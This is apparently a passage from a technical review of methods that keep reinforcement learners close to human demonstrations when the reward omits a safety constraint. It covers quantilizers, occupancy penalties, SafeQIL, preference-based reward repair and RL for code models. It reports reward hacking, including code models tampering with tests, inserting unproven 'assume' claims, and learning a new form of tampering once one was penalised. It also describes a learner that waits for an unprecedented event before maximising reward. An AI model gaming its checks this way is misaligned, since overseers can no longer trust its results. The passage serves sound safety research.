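The hospital anchor enters the ward on 2 per cent of trips and does 10 points of harm each time, an average of 0.2 per trip. With $q = 0.1$, the bound on this harm, which the reward omits, is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 per trip. The tenth of the anchor's behaviour that the critic ranks highest consists of all the ward trips (2 per cent) and enough detours to make up the other 8 per cent. The quantilizer therefore goes through the ward on one trip in five, and its expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the bound. This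 would not change if the critic valued the ward route at a million, because the quantilizer uses only the critic's ranking.

The specified return rises from 2.08 to 2.8, but the intended value falls from 1.88 to 0.8. A quantilizer selects the ward trips first because they score well, though for the wrong reason. With $q = 0.02$, it would go through the ward every time.

Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same limit on cost earns a higher expected utility. MIRI's summary notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose the harm occurs only if the robot takes a shortcut at each of two junctions, and that the anchor takes each one 2 per cent of the time, independently. The anchor does harm on 0.04 per cent of trips. A robot that applies $q = 0.1$ separately at each junction does harm on 4 per cent of trips, which is a hundred times as often. Applying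 it once to the whole trip would limit the increase to at most tenfold, but the robot would then have to compare complete trips instead of single turns.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, argues that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how much good the terms omitted from the reward can add, as when they are all harms, but can fail when they include benefits. If the driver stops on one trip in twenty to help a patient who has fallen, those trips score badly on speed. None of them are in the best-scoring tenth, so the quantilizer never stops to help. When the specified reward underrates what demonstrators do in this way, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee.

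Carey also proves that a strategy can be arbitrarily bad if it has any chance of taking an action the demonstrators never take, because the reward function could omit a harm caused by that action, and their behaviour would not rule this out. He says that the published methods combining reinforcement learning with imitation, including that of Nair and colleagues, do not allow for errors in the reward function and can perform arbitrarily badly when it has them.

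Carey's experiments used three games with a misleading reward. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to hop. Another rewarded the score in video pinball, where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey approximated a quantilizer by cloning only the highest-scoring demonstrations. All three optimisers earned a high specified reward but did badly on the intended one, where the quantilizers beat them. In the hopping game, cloning the best 1 per cent of 3,835 demonstrations also did substantially better than cloning them all. In the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

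Cloning the highest-scoring demonstrations produced unsafe policies on all 15 of Haroon and Fleming's tasks. This result is consistent with the quantilizer bound, because their recordings included unsafe behaviour and the bound allows a quantilizer to multiply the cost of the demonstrations it starts from.

### Penalising where the learner ends up

A learner can stay close to the anchor's behaviour at every step and still reach states that the anchor never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this result in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The specified reward penalised insulin use, so the learner gave slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step. Each dose looked normal, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

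Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They penalise the chi-squared divergence between the learner's occupancy and the anchor's,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the learner does something the anchor rarely does. If the anchor takes the ward route 2 per cent of the time, a robot that always takes it has a KL divergence of 3.9 from the anchor and a chi-squared divergence of 49.

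Their main theorem assumes that the specified reward $\tilde R$ and the intended reward $R$ have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the situations that the anchor meets. Write $\Delta J$ for a policy's gain in average reward over the anchor, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the anchor. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

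If the right-hand side is positive, the learner has improved on the anchor by the designer's real standard, even though nobody measured that standard. They prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give this guarantee.

Suppose the hospital's anchor takes the detour on 88 per cent of trips, uses the ward on 2 per cent, and gets stuck on the other 10 per cent, each of which scores −20. The specified and intended values then have a correlation of 0.98, because both depend mostly on whether the robot got stuck. Maximising the specified reward would still send every trip through the ward. With the penalty strength that the theorem suggests, the best policy never gets stuck but still takes the detour on about 96 per cent of trips, using the ward on the other 4 per cent. Its intended value averages 1.7, compared with −0.3 for the anchor.

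But without the stuck trips, the correlation becomes −1, because on the remaining trips a higher specified value always means a lower intended one, and the theorem no longer applies. A more skilled demonstrator has fewer failed trips, where both rewards are low, so better demonstrations make the theorem's assumption harder to satisfy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

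| Simulation | Anchor | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the insulin task, where small changes in dose add up, only the occupancy penalty improved on the anchor. In the COVID task, where the specified reward omits political cost, the same penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap between the anchor and a policy trained on the true reward.

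These figures are also favourable because, for each entry, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a designer with a missing constraint can't observe. Their formula for the strength needs the correlation $\rho$, which also depends on the true reward. Occupancy penalties did work over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, but they are harder to compute because the learner has to train a second network to distinguish its own states and actions from the anchor's.

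Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption and optimise for the worst case. Of all the rewards whose correlation with the specified one is $\rho$, they take the one that makes the learner's policy look worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. The problem reduces to maximising

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2},$$

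with $\tilde R$ rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the anchor. The penalty is heavier than Laidlaw and colleagues' when the correlation is weak. Relative to the reward term, its weight at $\rho = 0.5$ is 1.73 instead of 0.87. The subtraction inside the square root gives some of this back when a departure from the anchor earns a lot of specified reward.

The correlation places no limit on how harmful an action could be if the anchor never takes it, so the learner has to treat every such action as arbitrarily harmful. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their results varied less as the correlation changed. A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The designer can then see which features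 the worst case depends on, and might notice "distance to the nearest patient" among them, but only if someone thought to list it.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested an anchor on simulated driving, a task with many unwritten rules. The cars learned by self-play, with copies of one policy driving every vehicle in the scene. The reward was 1 point for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It had no term for keeping to one side, giving way, leaving a gap or driving at a reasonable speed.

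The researchers first trained an anchor policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. They used only the driving of the car that carried the sensors, which had an expert at the wheel. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. In every situation the new policy encountered, a small penalty on KL(anchor ‖ new policy) pulled it towards the anchor's behaviour. A full run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

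Cornelisse and colleagues then put a single trained car into 10,000 unfamiliar scenes where all other road users replayed recorded human trajectories. Some collisions are unavoidable in this test, because a replayed car can't brake for the trained car and may hit it from behind. The researchers therefore count at-fault collisions separately.

| Human data for the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed cleanly |
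|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent but raised off-road events from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, so the share of clean trips changed little.

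The anchor reduced collisions by supplying information the reward lacked, namely which conventions other people use when driving. The reward already penalised crashes, and the cars without an anchor had learned to avoid hitting each other, colliding in 1.0 per cent of self-play tests. They did worse in human traffic. A policy that has only ever met copies of itself can settle on any conventions that work between copies, such as squeezing through narrow gaps that the other car will leave open. Human drivers follow different conventions, and the specified reward doesn't favour one set over another.

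The changes in driving style fit this explanation. Cornelisse and colleagues' videos show the anchored cars keeping longer gaps, cutting in less and yielding at junctions. The anchored cars also took longer to arrive, averaging 64 steps of a tenth of a second per trip, compared with 38 without the anchor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point for arriving at step 38 is worth 0.68 at the start of the trip and a point at step 64 is worth 0.53, so the slower driving reduces the discounted reward by about 0.16 points. A Q-filter with an accurate critic would therefore stop holding the cars to the slower driving.

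The reward also does not account for crash severity, since it deducts one point whether the crash is a scrape or a high-speed impact. The car without an anchor had 213 at-fault crashes, and 23 per cent of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. An anchored car had 62, of which 2 per cent were that severe.

The learner copied the clone selectively. Driving alone, the 30-minute clone completed only 37 per cent of its trips cleanly. Crashing loses a lot of specified reward and driving slowly loses little, so a penalty that responds to the size of the gain will tend to remove the crashes and keep the slow driving. That is encouraging for courtesies that sacrifice little reward, but it gives no assurance that the learner will respect a limit when doing so sacrifices a lot.

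The learner may have kept some of the clone's errors. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded human trajectories in their simulator, the cars left the road in 0.8 per cent of cases. Rounding the movements to the simulator's fixed set of actions raised this to 1.2 per cent. Rounding can make a human driver appear to clip a kerb, and the clone is trained to imitate that error along with the driver's real behaviour. This could explain the rise in off-road events, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

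An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), shows the same trade-off. It also used 30 minutes of human data, with a reward only for reaching the destination. Against replayed traffic in new scenes, the anchor lowered collisions from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent but raised off-road events from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent. The recordings were noisier, with more than 12 per cent of replayed human drives leaving the road. The anchored policy left the road in only 3.5 per cent of cases when it drove among copies of itself in the training scenes, so reinforcement learning had corrected much of the noise.

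Neither study had people interact with the policies. Replayed drivers can't react, and the evidence for yielding and longer gaps comes from watching videos. On the 200 hardest scenes, the newer policies' at-fault rate was 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. Cars can also learn human conventions without an anchor. Those trained directly against replayed human traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in this test, though they collided more often than the anchored cars when driving with copies of themselves. A large model trained only to imitate 52 days of recordings did worse, with an at-fault rate of 1.6 per cent, although it moved more like the human drivers than any anchored policy did.

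### When the anchor is only a model of the demonstrator

The hospital anchor takes the ward route 2 per cent of the time, but the driver may never have taken it. Suppose a statistical learner starts by treating every rate of ward use as equally likely, then watches 48 detours in a row. It will predict the ward on the next trip with a probability of 1 in 50. The 2 per cent is the learner's remaining uncertainty, and at $\tau = 1$ it is enough for a reward-seeking robot to take the ward route more than half the time.

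*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds a general argument on this. Training a clone makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small, and the anchor penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small, but the learner can still be far from the demonstrator. If the driver never enters the ward, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{driver}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ is only 0.02. A robot that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{driver})$ is infinite because the robot sometimes enters the ward.

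Their main theorem concerns new situations. It applies to an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the recordings so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, such as the hospital's first power cut, and then pursues maximum reward. No recording contains a power cut, so the recordings provide no evidence against the longer program. The imitator has to keep giving it some probability, and the shorter the extra code, the higher that probability.

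A learner can therefore wait for a power cut and then start maximising reward while staying within a modest KL limit. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the learner goes on maximising reward and however safe the demonstrator was. Cohen and Hutter keep their pessimistic agent cautious with a similar device, a model that matches everything until an unprecedented event and then predicts disaster. Here, the same kind of unfalsifiable possibility gives the learner room to misbehave. Further recordings help only as the supply of simple, unprecedented events runs out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

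Their experiment looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. The learner played a teacher and an untouched copy of Mixtral played the student. The learner's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a separate network rated them. The same untouched model served as the anchor. Cohen and colleagues built the policy so that its total KL divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget, either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. A budget of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain if the anchor would produce it once in about 22,000 conversations.)

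When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the anchor, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short turns fit more replies into the conversation, so the empty replies added up to a lot of reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After that, the anchor also predicted silence because the conversation so far had been silent, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. A second language model that compared transcripts preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat version 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time.

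When the conversations were made longer with the budget held fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per word still falls, which can make the learner seem closer to the anchor, so a designer who monitors that average would think the longer conversations were safer.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a learner can use a small budget to lock an imitator into a simple behaviour that people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues guess, reasonably, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations goes like this. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, and that no existing system resembles the ideal imitator. The penalty for silence also falls only if the anchor takes earlier actions into account, as a language model does.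 If the anchor depended only on the robot's present position, each trip through the ward that the robot was certain to take would incur the full penalty of 3.9 nats.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives zero probability to the driver entering the ward, so does the anchor, and a policy-first penalty rules the route out. If the set includes the true model of the driver, a learner within any given distance of this anchor is at least as close to the driver. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the robot asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the need for help falls towards zero over time.

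Nobody has built such an anchor for a realistic task, because the calculation is intractable. Several cloned networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might fail to account for the same possibility.

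## Correcting the values of shortcuts the demonstrator avoided

An anchor does not change the critic's scores, so the ward route still scores 6 and the detour 2. A designer could instead change the scores so that a learner that maximises value takes the detour. The information for this correction has to come from a source other than the specified reward, such as the demonstrations or a person who answers questions.

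### Penalising unfamiliar states

The SafeQIL algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros has no cloning loss, so the actor follows the critic in every state, and the demonstrations affect the robot only by changing what the critic learns.

Alongside the critic, SafeQIL trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell demonstrated states from states on the learner's own trips. Its output $\phi(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ came from a demonstration. For steps that the learner took itself, the critic in effect trains on

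$$R = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + (1 - \phi(s)) \log \phi(s)$$

in place of the specified reward $r$. In a familiar state $\phi$ is close to 1, and the learner gets almost the full reward. In an unfamiliar state it gets mostly the penalty $\log \phi(s)$, which is about −3 when $\phi$ is 5 per cent.

Suppose the four steps of the ward route begin, in turn, at the junction, two ward states, and a familiar spot outside the destination. The demonstrator never entered the ward, so only the two ward states are unfamiliar.

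| Discriminator's output in the ward | Value of ward route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 1% | −1.1 | 2 |

The correction works only if the discriminator is confident enough. The calculation doesn't include the harm to patients, so an empty storeroom that the driver never crossed would get the same penalty as the ward.

SafeQIL also caps the scores of unfamiliar states. For each one, it looks up the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value $Q_{cap}$ of what the demonstrator did there. It then adds the loss

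$$\left(\max(Q, Q_{cap}) - Q_{cap}\right)^2,$$

which pulls the critic's score down if it is above the cap and does nothing otherwise. (Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the match as the closest state, but their formula selects the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is probably a slip.)

The cap depends heavily on which state SafeQIL chooses as the match. With $\phi$ at 5 per cent, the first ward state is worth 3.2. If SafeQIL matches that state to the first stretch of corridor, which is worth 3, a fully enforced cap lowers the ward route to 2, the same as the detour. If SafeQIL matches it to the far end of the corridor, which is worth 9, the cap has no effect.

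Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that an unfamiliar state is worth no more than the closest demonstrated states that the learner can reach from it. This bound doesn't guarantee that the shortcut ranks below the demonstration, because the ward leads to a demonstrated state right outside the destination. The proof also assumes that familiarity is binary and that penalties never exceed task rewards. They acknowledge that the bound can fail when the discriminator outputs probabilities, as theirs does, so they enforce it through training.

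For demonstrated steps, the critic uses the full specified reward and the demonstrator's recorded next action. It therefore evaluates the turn into the corridor as the start of a complete detour, even if the learner would currently leave by the side door.

A Q-filter uses the critic's scores to choose which demonstrations the learner copies. SafeQIL instead uses the demonstrations to limit the critic's scores, so a more accurate critic no longer undoes the driver's caution. But its discriminator takes only states as input. In familiar states, SafeQIL learns from the specified reward as usual, so it would not preserve a habit such as sounding the horn at a blind corner.

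### Results on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of environments that score reward and safety violations separately. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a series of targets among hazards, and in PointCircle it has to stay inside a boundary. In CarButton and CarPush, a car presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding obstacles. They recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each task, all without any safety violations. The learners received the reward but not the violation scores.

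The experiments compared SafeQIL with soft actor-critic (SAC), the method it builds on, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. ICRL is the constraint network of Anwar and colleagues, tested with two groups of settings, and VICRL is a variant that keeps a probability distribution over constraints. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward. Each entry gives average reward, then average cost, over three training runs.

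| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.39 / 0 | 24.28 / 0 | 14.11 / 0 | 7.46 / 0 |
| SAC | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.06 / 29.28 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
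| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |

On the first three tasks, SAC earned more reward than the human by breaking constraints that the human respected. But on CarPush, SAC did worse than the human on both the specified reward and cost.

SafeQIL cut SAC's cost by 30 per cent on PointGoal and by more than 75 per cent on the other tasks. No learner matched the human's zero cost on any task. SafeQIL did best on PointCircle, where it earned slightly more reward than the human, but VICRL earned nearly the same reward there with less than a fifth of the cost. On PointGoal, SafeQIL earned less than half the human's reward and still broke the constraints often. Its rewards on CarButton and CarPush were negative, which means it largely failed at those tasks, so its lower cost there may partly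 reflect having fewer chances to hit things.

The CarButton result is also very uncertain, because the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across runs was 73, larger than the average. And Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and cost, which a designer can't do without measuring the cost.

They then removed parts of SafeQIL on PointGoal.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
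|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| No cap | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No separate training on demonstrated steps | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |

Removing the cap lowered the average cost but made it vary much more from run to run. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the cap makes safety more consistent. The figures fit that conclusion, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. There is stronger evidence that the penalty for unfamiliar states improves safety, because removing it raised the cost to nearly SAC's level.

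SafeQIL's cost rose from 34 to 44 on PointGoal and from 57 to 77 on CarPush with eight times as many demonstrations, although showing the discriminator more of the safe region might be expected to help. With four times as many, reward on PointGoal did reach 11.30, about the human's level, at an unchanged cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted between sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions and values, but they haven't tested this.

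### Repairing the reward function

SafeQIL has to treat everything undemonstrated as suspect because it has no other evidence of harm. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, get such evidence by asking a person to compare examples of behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's reward function $\hat r$ and adds a learned correction $g$.

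Each round first trains a policy on the current reward. The method records $k$ runs of this policy and $k$ runs of a reference policy, which might be cloned from a few demonstrations. A person then says which run is better in each of the $k^2$ pairs. The method fits $g$ to all the answers so far, and the next round trains a policy on $\hat r + g$.

In the hospital, the trained robot goes through the ward and the reference policy takes the detour. The person prefers the detour, while the reward function ranks the ward route higher. A correction could fix the ranking by raising the detour's value or by lowering the ward route's. To favour lowering, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise

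$$L_{pref} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{pairs } \hat r \text{ ranked correctly}}{\text{average}} \left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{pairs } \hat r \text{ ranked wrongly}}{\text{average}} g(\tau_{preferred})^2,$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. $L_{pref}$ is the usual loss for learning from comparisons and makes the corrected reward agree with the person. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes where the original reward already agreed. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the preferred run, so most of the correction falls on the rejected one.

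This suits a missing constraint, because the problem there is that a shortcut earns too much reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards, likewise identifies a high reward for a bad output as the error that leads to reward hacking. Lowering the shortcut's value also means the robot can still improve on the demonstrator. Suppose the hospital has a safe seven-step passage, worth 3, that the driver never noticed. Once the ward route's value falls below 3, the robot takes the passage. SafeQIL would penalise the passage because it is unfamiliar.

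Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested learning without the two extra terms on a harder layout of the tomato-watering grid that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The reference policy watered only a few of the tomatoes. Simulated human preferences for its runs raised the reward of everything it did, so the learner copied it and never explored the rest of the grid.

Their theorem states that if two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the intended objective. By then, the person has compared the two policies' runs. The trained policy's runs rank highest under the corrected reward, because training maximised it, and that reward matches the person's judgement on every pair. So the person must also consider those runs at least as good as the reference policy's.

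This argument relies on the strong assumptions that the person never makes a mistake and judges each run by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that the comparisons cover every run either policy could produce, that the corrected reward fits all the comparisons, and that training finds the best policy for that reward. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that the final policy is the best available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the learner overtakes the reference policy and then stops improving, because every new comparison agrees with the reward it already has. They also prove bounds on the total loss during learning, but for a version with extra exploration that they did not use in the main experiments.

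Those experiments used the tomato grid and Laidlaw and colleagues' other three simulations. In all four, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy. After two corrections, the method beat every alternative except in the traffic simulation, where it tied with learning a whole reward from comparisons. It also beat training on the original reward with an occupancy penalty, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best version of that penalty.

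Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one hardly changed performance, so the reference needs to provide a useful contrast but doesn't need to be skilled. The original reward must contain some information about the task, because the method failed on the tomato grid when it started from a random reward function. A repaired reward can also fail with longer training. In the insulin simulation, the true results eventually got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than the repair process had.

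### What a question settles, and what it costs

After five detours by one driver, the designer in the earlier example gave a 25 per cent probability to a constraint, and further detours could not raise it. A single comparison can. Suppose the designer shows a ward trip and a detour to a nurse who knows what matters on the ward, and that the nurse chooses between them with the probabilities that preference-learning methods usually assume,

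$$P(\text{prefers detour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_{detour} - V_{ward})}},$$

where $V$ is the intended value of each route. If the ward route does 10 points of harm, its value is −4 and the nurse picks the detour 99.8 per cent of the time. If it does none, its value is 6 and the nurse picks the detour 1.8 per cent of the time. One answer in favour of the detour therefore raises the probability of a constraint from 25 to 95 per cent. Ignorance no longer explains the evidence, because the nurse has seen both routes.

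A less reliable nurse, who responds as if the differences in value were half as large, would raise the probability to only 73 per cent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same change on the tomato grid and found that it noticeably reduced performance, while a 10 per cent increase in noise had no effect. The nurse also has to notice the harm, and a recording that shows the robot's path but not a frightened patient might make the ward route look better.

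The reward-repair experiments compared 361 pairs of runs per round for traffic and for tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for COVID. At a minute per pair, one round would take a person about 6 hours for traffic and 104 hours for COVID. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged that experts would be too expensive, so they simulated the labels from the true reward. A person might work faster by ranking whole sets of runs, since the 361 pairs involve only 38 different runs, but the experiments didn't try this.

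A designer can also ask about safety separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost from answers about which of two runs is safer and whether each run is within the acceptable limit. They found that the usual preference model underestimates danger. It learns to rank runs correctly but makes the distribution of costs too symmetrical. In reality, a few runs have very high costs, because a robot that hits one obstacle often goes on to hit more. They therefore require the predicted cost of an unsafe run to exceed the limit by a margin.

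On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task similar to PointGoal, Li and colleagues' learner earned a reward of 23.41 at a cost of 18.50, within the limit of 20. A learner that saw the true cost earned 23.50 at a cost of 20.70, and the usual preference model led to a cost of 26.97. SafeQIL did worse, with a reward of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22, but it had only demonstrations, whereas Li and colleagues used safety labels and assumed that they contained no errors. These labels also require someone to judge safety separately from performance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that most constraint-learning methods need this separation in advance, while people's preferences often mix several objectives.

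Choosing questions well can reduce the feedback a person has to give. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot whose reward omits a breakable vase can ask only a limited number of questions. It asks about the states where it expects to learn the most about side effects, and chooses the form of feedback, such as a correction or an approval, the same way.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use inconsistencies between demonstrations to choose the question. Their example is a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is proportional to

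$$\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, f_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $f_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they gave it. The recordings reveal only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, which is zero in both cases. The robot therefore names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

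Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed participants its current behaviour. The effect of naming the feature is small, and the test favoured that approach. Merker and colleagues told participants all four objectives in advance, the robot always named the right feature, and only the demonstrations given after an explanation received extra weight on that feature.

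The hospital driver's trips would never trigger such a question. The driver keeps the same distance from the ward on every trip, and the method assumes that the demonstrator cared about any feature that varies little. It would infer that the distance matters, whether the driver was protecting the patients or did not know about the other route.

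## Language models trained on human examples and then on a reward

A language model that writes code also learns from demonstrations and then from a reward. It first learns to predict text that people have written, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers often continue the cloning on worked solutions to particular tasks, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For programming tasks, success usually means passing a set of tests.

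Programmers who fix a bug respect constraints that this reward leaves out. They don't edit the tests to make them pass, change the problem description to match a faulty program, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A model that uses one of these shortcuts gets the same reward as it would for an honest solution. On a problem it can't solve, a shortcut is the only way to get any reward.

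### Rules that developers had to add

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover that checks programs against their specifications. The model receives a working program and must write its specification. It earns 0.05 for a readable answer, 0.15 more if the result compiles, 0.30 more if the proof succeeds, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs that the program could never produce.

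A person given this job would leave the program unchanged, but none of those rewards depends on doing so. A model could rewrite the program to make it easy to verify, or insert an "assume" statement, which makes the prover accept a claim without proof. It could also write a specification consisting only of "true", which every program satisfies. That would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the proof would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to any answer that uses any of these methods.

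The researchers also tried removing the reward for a successful proof, and the model exploited its absence. The model's specifications ruled out 29 per cent of the wrong outputs, up from 22 per cent, but Dafny could verify fewer of its answers than before any reinforcement learning.

Such rules cover only the shortcuts someone has noticed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalised the one form of test tampering their monitor could detect. The model then learned a different form and used it on about 26 per cent of attempts.

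A preference for small changes is harder to turn into a rule. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in programs from coding competitions. Most of the human fixes changed very little. With a reward for passing tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A model trained to imitate the human fixes kept its edits small but fixed fewer bugs. The experiment shows what a reward for passing tests encourages, but it doesn't show a model losing a habit it had copied, because the reward-trained model had not trained on the human fixes.

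### Tampering and looking up answers

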